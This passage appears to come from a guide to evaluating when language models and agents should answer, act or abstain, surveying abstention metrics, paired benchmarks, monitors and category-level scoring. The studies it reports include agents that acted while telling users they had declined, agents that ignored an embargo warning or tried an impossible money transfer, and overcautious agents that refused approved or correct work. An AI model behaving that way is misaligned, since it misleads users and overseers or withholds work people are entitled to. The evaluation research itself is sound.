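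Kalai and colleagues compare a model that abstains whenever it is unsure with a copy that guesses instead. The copy gets the same score on every question the first model answers, and gains a point for each lucky guess on the rest. A developer who chooses between them on accuracy will pick the copy. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer containing a falsehood. Ravikumar points out that a blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question is worth a quarter of a point on average. A penalty of one third of a point for each wrong answer would cancel that gain.

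Search tools reduce the number of questions on which a model has to guess, but they do not change the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing conclusive, a guess still scores at least as well as an abstention. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, whatever a model's search ability, because some questions have no answer to find.

That guessing wins under such grading is a matter of arithmetic. How far it shapes the models that developers release is harder to establish. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested part of the claim by asking whether accuracy would discourage a developer from adopting a method that reduces errors. They gave four models the 4,326 short factual questions in a benchmark called SimpleQA. They then added a consistency check, in which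 the model answers twice, compares its two answers and abstains if they disagree. Coverage and selective accuracy follow from their published scores, to within a point or two:

| Model | Overall accuracy, plain → checked | Coverage, plain → checked | Selective accuracy, plain → checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 99% → 70% | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 93% → 56% | 53% → 75% |
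| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 96% → 51% | 51% → 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 67% → 54% | 55% → 63% |

The check made all four models' answers more trustworthy but lowered their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it for every model. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, all four models scored higher with the check than without it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, but the conflict between the two scores would remain because it comes from the grading.

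Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust its threshold for answering to the stakes. The rule can penalise errors or give credit for abstaining. A credit of L/(1 + L) points with no penalty creates the same incentive as a penalty of L points with no credit. When they announced a credit equivalent to a one-point penalty, GPT-5's penalised score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 per question and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, even without the consistency check.

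The models abstained more as the stakes rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by refusing every question. Ravikumar cites a similar result from 2025, in which only 3 of 36 models scored above zero on an index with a one-point penalty. The other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question, so a benchmark that states one is less like ordinary use. Benchmark designers can avoid choosing a penalty by publishing how many questions a model answered correctly, answered wrongly and left unanswered, as Ravikumar recommends. Readers can then compute coverage, selective accuracy and the score at whatever penalty suits their work.

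### Answering only the easy questions

Unlike ordinary accuracy, which encourages too many answers, selective accuracy encourages too few when used alone. A model that correctly answers one easy question out of a hundred and abstains from the rest has a selective accuracy of 100%. A developer could get a similar effect less obviously by raising the confidence threshold until the model answers only simple questions. Scoring each category of question separately makes this easier to spot.

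*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly and about 5% correctly, while the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. None of these figures shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers.

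A fair comparison therefore requires matched coverage. To compare models A and B, an evaluator would raise A's confidence threshold until A also answered only 60 questions. If 56 of those answers were right, A would be the better model even at B's coverage, whereas if only 50 were right, B would still be better at that coverage.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to study models trained to abstain. Using three open models and three sets of factual questions, they applied TruthRL, a training method that rewards a right answer with +1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. For comparison, they withheld the untrained models' least confident answers until coverage matched that of the trained models. On average, the trained models had lower selective risk.

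Better answers and better choices about what to withhold can both lower the risk, so they separated the two:

errors left = errors before − net corrections − errors withheld

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a method withholds 30 of its answers, 24 of which are wrong. That leaves 16 errors among 70 answers, a selective risk of 23%. If the method also corrects a net five of the remaining answers, 11 errors remain and the risk falls to 16%.

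Of the questions on which the trained models abstained, 84.3% were ones the original models had got wrong. The original models did equally well (84.6%) when they abstained using a confidence score based on sampling several answers and measuring how far they differed in meaning. With a cruder score based on the probability of the generated text, the figure was only 59.5%. Compared with the original models using the sampling-based score, TruthRL's remaining advantage came entirely from better answers. TruthRL's coverage was also hard to adjust. It barely changed when the researchers retrained with different rewards for abstaining, whereas an operator can change a confidence threshold at any time.

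### Forcing a guess after each abstention

A selective accuracy score does not show what an abstaining model would have said. It may have avoided an error or thrown away a correct answer. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, find out by letting the model answer or abstain and then, after each abstention, demanding its best guess. They compute

errors caught = wrong guesses withheld / all wrong answers and guesses

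correct answers kept = right answers given / all right answers and guesses

informedness = errors caught + correct answers kept − 1

Suppose model B is forced to guess on the 40 questions it left unanswered and gets 16 right and 24 wrong. By abstaining, B avoided 24 of 30 errors (80%) and kept 54 of 70 correct answers (77%), so its informedness is 0.57. Selective accuracy and coverage don't separate the 16 abstentions that lost a correct answer from the 24 that avoided an error. Abstaining on 40 questions at random would have avoided about 40% of the errors and kept about 60% of the correct answers, for an informedness of about zero.

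I-CALM is a prompt designed to improve this score. It contains an instruction to state confidence, a reminder of principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and a set of payoffs: +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. Under those payoffs, a model should answer only when it is more than 70% likely to be right.

Zong and colleagues tested the prompt on PopQA, a set of questions that emphasises little-known facts. On GPT-5 mini, a simpler instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain gave the highest selective accuracy, 78%, compared with about 65% for I-CALM. But under the simpler instruction the model answered only 29% of the questions and kept fewer than half of the answers it would have got right. Informedness was also lower under this instruction, at 0.35 compared with 0.44 for I-CALM. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, answered only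 0.2% of the questions when given the simpler instruction.

I-CALM's record against a plain confidence threshold is mixed. At matched coverage, the informedness scores were:

| Model | Coverage | Confidence threshold | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 0.28 | 0.49 |

The paper reports that the prompt improved results by 28.7% on average, but this average includes an 8% loss on GPT-5 mini. The largest gain, 78%, was on Llama 3 8B, the oldest and weakest of the three models.

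GPT-5 mini also did not use the announced payoffs to calculate how confident it should be before answering. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, the model should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure, but the share of its answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. When they raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40, the best policy was to answer nothing, but the model still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right. Stated payoffs can therefore change how often a model abstains without making it follow the best policy for those payoffs.

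Forced guesses work best for questions with short, checkable answers. An evaluator can ask a model to guess a date, but needs a copy of the database to make an agent issue a refund it had declined.

### Comparison with random abstention

When a safeguard blocks some of an agent's answers, its developer may report how many fewer wrong answers reach users. But blocking answers at random also reduces the number of wrong answers. If an agent answers every question and gets a share w of them wrong, random blocking that reduces coverage to c leaves, on average, a share c × w of all questions with a wrong answer. Selective accuracy stays the same on average, because random blocking removes right and wrong answers in proportion.

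The consistency check in the SimpleQA experiment beats the baseline of random blocking. Per 100 questions, it removed about 30 of GPT-5's wrong answers and 7 of its right ones, whereas the baseline would have removed nearly equal numbers of each.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, applied the comparison to tool use. The safeguard was a program that watched the agent's trace while it worked on simulated calendar, weather and medical tasks. It made the agent abstain after a second tool error, or if the final answer contained a number that no tool had returned. It needed no further calls to a language model and took about seven millionths of a second per run. Three open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters) attempted 300 tasks each, with and without the monitor:

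| Model | Tasks answered with monitor | Wrong, no monitor | Wrong, with monitor | Wrong, random abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.7% | 55.3% | 31.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.0% | 45.0% | 37.0% | 32.9% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 86.7% | 43.0% | 39.0% | 37.3% |

The three "wrong" columns give shares of all tasks. The monitor reduced wrong answers on every model, by up to 24 percentage points, but random abstention at the same rate would have done at least as well. On Qwen2.5-7B, 29.9% of the answers that passed the monitor were right, compared with 44.7% of the unmonitored answers. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, treated the drop in wrong answers as a success. Gurram withdrew that claim in a later revision, after comparing the monitor with random abstention.

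The correctness labels behind this table are unreliable because they come from a simple text match, and Gurram found that such matches agreed with human graders no better than chance. The result for GPT-4o mini is more reliable because a program re-scored its runs against the correct tool results. Under text matching, the monitor had seemed slightly better than random on this model. Re-scoring showed that the unmonitored agent had got 100 of the 186 tasks stopped by the monitor wrong, whereas stopping the same number at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. Some of the difference comes from variation between runs, but the result gives no sign that the monitor could pick out wrong answers.

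One of the monitor's rules worked under the original text-match scoring. When the monitor stopped GPT-4o mini after repeated tool errors, the unmonitored agent's answer was wrong 85% of the time. The rule about unsupported numbers did worse than chance, partly because it flagged list numbering and parts of dates as invented figures. Most of the tool errors occurred because the agents had not received the tools' full argument lists. Once Gurram supplied the lists, these errors largely disappeared, leaving the repeated-error rule little to detect. All the models in the experiment are older and weaker than today's leading agents, so the percentages may not carry over, but researchers can use the same comparison to test any new monitor.

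### Calibration and discrimination

The alternative to an external monitor is to rely on the agent's own confidence, which raises questions of calibration and discrimination. In the table of five answers, the model's average confidence was 78% but only 60% of the answers were right, so it was overconfident by 18 points. Subtracting 18 points from every confidence would correct the average but would not change the order of the answers, so the risk-coverage curve would stay the same.

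The curve depends on discrimination. Evaluators measure this by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and calculating the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. The five answers form six pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in five of them, for a score of 83%. Random confidences would score about 50%.

An operator needs discrimination to get a good curve and calibration to choose a point on it. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and abstaining scores zero, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. A model whose confidence is 80% when its true chance of being right is 60% will answer when it should abstain. The operator can correct this by comparing the model's past confidence with its results and raising the threshold. No threshold will help if the model is just as confident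 in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

In the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models were particularly well calibrated on both *τ*-bench and GAIA. Discrimination generally improved on *τ*-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard summarises this as "Calibration Improves, but Discrimination Stagnates", which fits the results on GAIA better than those on *τ*-bench. GAIA is also the stronger test because it has 165 tasks, while *τ*-bench has 26.

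Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers have deliberately worked on calibration but not yet on discrimination. Rising success rates could also explain part of the difference, because a habitually confident agent becomes better calibrated when it succeeds more often, even if it gets no better at recognising its failures. Calibration also rose markedly when the researchers removed the *τ*-bench tasks known to contain errors, because a wrong answer key makes a justifiably confident agent look overconfident.

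## Scoring when an agent should not act

A user can ignore an agent's wrong answer but may be unable to undo a request it carried out wrongly. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancels the flight, then finds that the next departure has no window seats. It can explain the problem, but the traveller has already lost the original booking.

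The reason to stop may also appear late. An agent can start on a request that looks clear and learn from its third tool call that two records disagree, or that a file carries a warning against deletion. It therefore has to keep deciding whether to continue. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that an unchecked assumption at one step becomes the basis for the next, and that agents usually leave no record of the assumption.

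### Compliance bias

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian use the term "compliance bias" for the incentive to proceed without the necessary information, evidence or permission. Their argument resembles the one Kalai and colleagues make about guessing. Suppose a manager asks an agent to give Sarah a $500 bonus at a company with two Sarahs. Picking one at random gives the agent an even chance of producing the database state needed to pass, while asking which Sarah the manager means uses up some of its limited turns and scores nothing if the benchmark has no simulated user to reply.

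Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian see the same incentive in training, where human raters tend to prefer confident, finished work, and in product statistics, where every question an agent asks can make it look less efficient.

The arithmetic is sound for requests like the bonus, but completion scoring can also reward inaction, as it did when the do-nothing agent passed 38% of *τ*-bench's airline tasks. *Designing for Doubt* also found errors in both directions when it tested seven models on 120 hazardous requests, where the agent should stop, and 24 safe ones, which the user had already explicitly approved. Llama 3.1 8B carried out 92% of the safe requests but stopped on only 51% of the hazardous ones. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped on 62% of the hazardous requests but carried out only 29% of the safe ones, although its system prompt told it not to delay.

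The paper calls both patterns compliance bias, but an incentive to proceed doesn't explain why a model would refuse an action that the user has approved. The results better support the paper's practical advice to report both how often an agent stops when it should and how often it acts when it should. The paper also recommends counting how many refusals name the missing detail or permission, since a vague refusal gives the user little to act on.

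### Pairs of tasks that differ in one change

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, test for both errors with 263 pairs of tasks. The two versions of a task share a simulated environment and differ in one change to the request, the stored data or the tools. In the should-act version, the agent has everything it needs. In the should-abstain version, the change gives it a reason to refuse or ask a question. The reasons fall into eight scenarios:

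| Reason to stop | Example | When the agent can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | "Send the patient's record", without saying which patient | Before using any tool |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe | Before using any tool |
| Conflicting constraints | A rebooking request whose conditions contradict each other | Before using any tool |
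| High stakes | Posting the user's salary details to a company channel | Before using any tool |
| Insufficient tools | Converting a file when no tool can write the new format | Before using any tool |
| Tool failure | An essential tool always returns an error and has no substitute | During the task |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says a meeting is at 2 pm, but the calendar says 3 pm | During the task |
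| Emergent risk | Files in a folder due for clearing carry a "do not delete" tag | During the task |

About half of the pairs (131) ask the agent to take an action that changes state, such as sending an email or deleting a file. For these, a program searches the trace for the state-changing tool calls that the task requires. GPT-5.4 separately reads the agent's final message and classifies it as acting or abstaining. The agent passes the should-act version if it makes all the required calls and its message is classified as acting. It passes the should-abstain version if it makes none of those calls and explicitly declines or asks for clarification.

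In the other 132 pairs, the task is a report or a check. The agent's message is the output being graded, so the grade depends only on the judge's verdict. Two other language models re-judged the responses of three agents and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 92% to 97% of them.

Liu and colleagues compute four scores:

act accuracy = should-act versions passed / all pairs

abstain accuracy = should-abstain versions passed / all pairs

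paired accuracy = pairs with both versions passed / all pairs

conditioned abstention rate = pairs with both versions passed / pairs with the should-act version passed

Suppose an agent is tested on 100 pairs. It passes 80 of the should-act versions and 60 of the should-abstain versions, and in 46 pairs it passes both. Its paired accuracy is 46%. Its conditioned abstention rate, which is how often it abstains when it should on tasks it can otherwise handle, is 46/80, or 57.5%.

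An agent that always acts can pass every should-act version, but it fails every should-abstain version. An agent that always refuses passes only the should-abstain versions. Both can average 50% across the individual tasks, but their paired accuracy is zero because they never pass both versions of a task. Acting at random doesn't help much. If an agent acts with probability q regardless of the task, it passes both versions with probability at most q(1 − q), which peaks at 25% when q is one half.

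Act accuracy is a looser test than task success. It measures only whether the agent went ahead, so a report full of mistakes can still pass.

### Results for 17 models

The 17 models ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each attempted every task once. The scores below are averages over the eight scenarios:

| Model | Act accuracy | Abstain accuracy | Paired accuracy | Conditioned abstention rate |
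|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.0% | 42.8% | 36.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 33.0% | 40.9% |
| Mean of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 are tied. Among the pairs where both produced usable runs, Gemini passed 35 that Opus failed, and Opus passed 36 that Gemini failed. Gemini nearly always acted when it should but missed about a third of the reasons to stop. Opus caught more of those reasons but more often failed to act on a sound request. Opus was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting.

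Skill at acting is a poor predictor of skill at stopping. If the two were unrelated, average paired accuracy would be about 48% (80.6% × 59.1%), and the actual figure is 45.7%. For individual models, passing the should-act version of a pair was associated with a very slightly lower chance of passing the should-not-act version.

A model can abstain more often because it recognises problems better or simply because it is more reluctant to act. Liu and colleagues separate these with a method from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of should-abstain tasks on which the model abstains, and F the share of should-act tasks on which it abstains. Then

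discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

bias towards acting = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the centre of a normal curve. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have almost the same discrimination (1.78 and 1.73), but their biases towards acting are 0.47 and 0.01. Most of the difference between them is therefore in how readily they act. DeepSeek V4 Pro discriminates about as well as its predecessor, V3.2, but is more inclined to act.

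Mean paired accuracy ranged from 67% when the agent lacked a suitable tool to 28% when the evidence conflicted. Some of the expected refusals are debatable. In one conflicting-evidence task, a user's location log has two entries about 7 km apart within ten minutes. To pass, the agent must treat the log as faulty, on the grounds that nobody could walk that fast. None of the models did. Some suggested that the user was in transit, which is a reasonable explanation if the user was travelling by car.

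Each paired score has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, and the choice of harness also affects scores. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.1% in a different harness, higher than the best result in the main experiment. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek have since released newer models.

### Four outcomes when the agent should stop

A should-abstain task can end in four ways, depending on what the agent did and what it told the user:

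| Outcome | What the agent did | What it told the user | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful abstention | Withheld the action | Declined or asked a question | 59.9% |
| Implicit abstention | Withheld the action | Gave no sign of declining | 17.8% |
| No abstention | Acted or delivered the report | Gave no sign of declining | 19.7% |
| Post-hoc abstention | Acted | Claimed to have declined | 2.6% |

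Post-hoc abstention was the rarest outcome, occurring in 115 runs, but it is the most dangerous because the user has no reason to look for damage. GPT-5.1 did this in 10.1% of its should-abstain runs on state-changing tasks, and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%. A judge that read only the final message would have passed all 115 runs. Searching the trace caught 98. The other 17 passed because they were on report tasks, which are graded on the message alone.

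Implicit abstention, where the agent stops silently, is harder to classify because it does no harm but the user doesn't learn that anything went wrong. Liu and colleagues count it as a failure. If they gave it full credit, the highest paired accuracy would rise to 74.7%, and Kimi K2.5, which often abstained this way, would gain 24 points. Half credit would leave the ranking almost unchanged.

Checking the trace also reveals attempts that never took effect. One request was to transfer $5,000,000 from a personal account that held $4,825.33. GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all tried to send the money, and only the simulated bank's refusal stopped them. Because the balance did not change, a grader that checked only the final state would have missed these attempts.

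In the three scenarios where the problem appears during the task, 74% of the failures happened after a tool result had revealed the problem. GPT-5.4, for example, noted that a file was confidential and under embargo, then wrote the requested analysis anyway. In another 23% of the failures, the run ended without the problem coming to light. Better searching might help with those, but not with the larger group.

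### Making an agent more cautious

Developers can make an agent abstain more often by changing its system prompt. Liu and colleagues gave models detailed instructions to check each request for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and to refuse or ask if they found a problem. Paired accuracy rose from 40% to 63% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 37% to 58% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had both acted too readily before. For Claude Opus 4.7, the same instructions raised abstain accuracy from 79% to 93% but lowered act accuracy by about 20 points, so paired accuracy fell from 59% to 51%. An evaluation that measured only abstain accuracy would have recorded an improvement for Claude Opus 4.7.

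The gains probably overstate what an ordinary developer could achieve, because the researchers wrote the instruction with the eight scenarios in mind. They also tested a single sentence permitting the agent to ask or decline, written as if by someone who had not seen the benchmark. It raised Gemini 3 Flash to 56% and DeepSeek V4 Pro to 48%.

Coding agents show a similar trade-off. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 200 tasks that required no change to the code, such as reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. The agents tended to edit the code anyway. Telling them to reproduce the bug first helped somewhat, but it also made them stop when a partly fixed bug still needed a patch.

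The most extreme case is GPT-4o in *Designing for Doubt*. Mild advice to avoid guessing and to confirm sensitive operations raised the share of hazardous requests on which it stopped from 53% to 83%, but reduced the number of safe requests it carried out from 19 of 24 to one. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian then added a program that checked each tool call before it ran, and the agent stopped on 90% of hazardous requests and carried out 92% of safe ones. They credit the program, but they had also added a line to the prompt telling the agent not to ask again once the user had confirmed. That line alone could explain much of the recovery on safe requests.

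### Missing tools and needless questions

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), a test of in-car voice assistants, has separate tasks for recognising limits and for avoiding needless questions. It has 100 ordinary tasks, such as changing the destination to Paris, and 90 impossible tasks made from these by removing a tool, one of its parameters or part of its results. If the route-finding tool is removed, for example, the agent passes only if it admits that it cannot find a route.

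Another 50 tasks contain an ambiguity that the agent must resolve before acting. If several routes lead to Paris and nothing indicates which the driver prefers, the agent should ask. If the driver's stored preferences say to take the fastest route, it should look them up, and asking counts as a failure. An agent therefore can't pass these tasks by always guessing or by always asking. The main score is pass^3, the share of tasks passed on all three attempts:

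| Model | Ordinary tasks | Impossible tasks | Ambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 48% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 60% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 57% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 59% | 41% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 31% | 22% |

Claude Opus 4.6 led on ordinary tasks but scored 12 points below GPT-5 at reporting what it could not do. Kirmayr and colleagues attribute about 90% of GPT-5's failures on ambiguous tasks to acting too early. That category seems to include both guessing and asking the driver before checking the stored data, so the figure doesn't show which error was more common. The simulated driver, also a language model, made mistakes too, including 22 in GPT-5's 450 runs on impossible tasks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

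Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, measure needless questions with an over-clarification rate, the share of unambiguous tasks on which the agent asks for clarification. They gave five models, including versions of Claude, Llama and Amazon's Nova, 60 office tasks in which the agent might email the wrong Alex or move the wrong meeting. When the agents had to act, they completed 74% of runs correctly and chose the wrong target in the other 26%. They then added a confidence gate, which let an agent act only if one candidate was clearly the best match. Wrong-target actions fell to zero, but the agents completed only 31.7% of runs.

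The gated agents' over-clarification rate was 0%, which the paper takes as a sign that the gate adds little friction to clear requests. But the rate covers only tasks with a single plausible target, so it leaves out those with several similar candidates, even when the details point to the right one. The published rates imply that only five of the 60 tasks were impossible to resolve without asking. The gated agents rightly stopped in all 25 runs of those five tasks, but they also stopped in 180 of the other 275 runs (65%).

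Some of those 180 stops prevented mistakes. But the agents completed 222 runs correctly without the gate and 95 with it, so at least 127 stops blocked work that the agents had done correctly when made to act. An over-clarification rate that covered every task with a recoverable target would have shown this loss.

Even when an agent is right to ask a question, the question helps only if the answer could change its plan. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, and withheld both facts that would change the best plan and similar-sounding facts that would not. The agents uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that did not. Their initial plans were unworkable on 58% to 98% of tasks when facts were missing, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts.

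## Breaking scores down by category

Many benchmarks mix very different kinds of tasks and lead with a single total score. That total depends partly on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains, so two agents with quite different weaknesses can get the same total. Scoring each category separately shows those weaknesses, but each score is then based on fewer tasks.

### The overall score as a weighted average

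Suppose a benchmark has 400 tasks. In 280 of them nothing unusual happens. In another 40 the agent finds outdated evidence, in 40 the request takes a false claim for granted, and in 40 a tool fails. Two models attempt them all:

| Category | Tasks | Model A passes | Model B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 280 | 266 (95%) | 224 (80%) |
| Stale evidence | 40 | 16 (40%) | 30 (75%) |
| False premise | 40 | 12 (30%) | 30 (75%) |
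| Failed tool | 40 | 20 (50%) | 30 (75%) |
| All tasks | 400 | 314 (78.5%) | 314 (78.5%) |
| Mean of the four categories | | 53.75% | 76.25% |

As long as every task belongs to exactly one category,

overall score = sum over categories of (share of tasks in the category × pass rate in the category)

For model A this is 0.7 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% + 0.1 × 30% + 0.1 × 50% = 78.5%. The pass rate on ordinary tasks counts seven times as much as each of the others, so A's 15-point lead there cancels out its deficits of 35, 45 and 25 points in the other three categories. If each category counts equally, B leads by 22.5 points.

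The weights depend on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark's designers wrote, and a user's requests may be mixed differently. If a share w of requests is ordinary and the rest are split evenly among the other three categories, A passes (40 + 55w)% of all requests and B passes (75 + 5w)%. The two tie when 70% of requests are ordinary, as in the benchmark. At 90%, A leads 89.5% to 79.5%, and at 50%, B leads 77.5% to 67.5%.

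Real agents also differ in this way. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested whether agents establish the necessary facts before they act. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases of five types. In one type the agent only judges a proposed action, without using tools. In the others it must investigate and then leave things alone, take one action, complete a chain of actions, or complete a workflow with branches. Four of the ten combinations of model and harness scored as follows (all figures are percentages):

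| Model and harness | Judge only | Investigate, don't act | One action | Chain | Branches | Overall | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.7 | 63.4 | 60.3 | 60.6 | 65.9 | 67.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 91.9 | 72.6 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 53.8 | 66.0 | 67.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 96.5 | 49.1 | 61.1 | 65.2 | 59.1 | 63.0 | 66.2 |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 97.7 | 34.3 | 32.1 | 12.1 | 34.1 | 37.7 | 42.1 |

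The top two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Opus 5, were about a point apart overall, but Qwen3.8-Flash was nine points better at investigating without acting, and Claude Opus 5 was twelve points better on branching workflows. GLM-5.2 tied for the best score at judging actions but completed only 12% of the chains. Anthropic has since released newer models.

### Hidden stratification

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) is an influential source of the worry about averages of this kind. It uses "hidden stratification" to mean that a dataset contains unrecognised subsets of cases, and that a model may do much worse on some of them than it does on average.

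Their most worrying example was a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87, so it ranked a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it 87% of the time. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, although about 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had one. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

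The model had apparently learned to rely partly on the drain, so it did worst on untreated patients, who were in the most danger and had the most to gain from a correct diagnosis. The overall figure did not show this because most of the positive cases were treated patients.

### Choosing the categories

An evaluator can define categories before seeing any results. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a model that detects hip fractures, using labels for the location and appearance of each fracture. The model found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Categories fixed in advance are easy to defend because nobody can have picked them to make a model look good, but they cover only the problems that someone thought of.

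Categories also tend to follow whatever the data already records. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), another paper on medical images, points out that important failures do not always match the recorded attributes. In an agent benchmark, tasks are easy to sort by application or request length, but someone has to check the evidence to sort them by whether it was out of date.

Another way to make a category is to change one thing in a task the agent can handle. Liu and colleagues did this for their eight reasons to stop, and scores varied widely across them. Because the two versions of a task are otherwise the same, a difference in results is good evidence that the change mattered. If stale-evidence tasks were written from scratch instead, they might also be longer or need more tools than ordinary tasks, and either could cause a low score. However, the altered tasks can be artificial, and the designer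 still has to think of what to change.

Evaluators can also search for unexpected groups of failures, either by reading through errors, as the radiologist did, or by using software. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax X-rays by the features the model had computed from them. In one pair of groups, 17% of the images in the high-error group showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group, so the software came close to the radiologist's discovery. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same method barely separated the subsets the researchers already knew about.

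*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests why such searches can fail. Training pushes a network to ignore incidental details, such as how a picture was taken, so searching the network's features may not help find a detail that causes errors.

### Finding a failure and explaining it

Model A's 30% score on false premises identifies a weakness but not its cause. The model may have failed to detect the false claims, or detected them and proceeded as if they were true. People tend to fill in their own explanations. In pilot studies for *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), participants who saw the same information about a model's failures came to different conclusions about its behaviour.

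Traces help narrow down why an agent failed. In the single-action cases of SafeActBench, the agents that acted did so too early, before establishing the facts, in 37% to 67% of runs. Once they had the facts, nine of the ten combinations of model and harness carried out the action correctly at least 93% of the time, so the failures arose mostly in the steps before the action. GLM-5.2 failed about equally often in its two harnesses, but for different reasons. In ZCode, it acted too early in about two thirds of runs and almost never failed to act. In Inspect, a shared harness, early actions fell to 29% and failures to act rose to 37%.

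To find out why agents act too early, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 cases, so that the agent no longer had grounds to act. Three agents still acted in about half of the runs. They had usually looked in the right place, since 65 of the 66 runs with an action included a call to the affected tool.

The researchers then gave the agent the relevant tool responses directly. The number of runs in which the agent acted fell from 23 to 18 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 20 to 14 for GLM-5.2 and from 23 to 13 for Qwen3.8-Flash, but only the drop for Qwen3.8-Flash was clearly larger than chance would explain. A failure to search can't explain the actions that remained. An explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect.

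Oddly, the agents were much more careful when the requester claimed to have checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, acting in only 6 to 10 of the 43 runs. The experiments rule out some explanations for premature action, but because they measure behaviour, they can't establish how a model interpreted the missing evidence.

### How precise a category score is

Model A passed 12 of the 40 false-premise tasks. If those tasks are a random sample of the ones that could have been written, the 95% interval for its true pass rate is about 18% to 45%. For the 280 ordinary tasks, the interval is narrower, from 92% to 97%.

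These figures use the Wilson interval. For a pass rate p on n tasks, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

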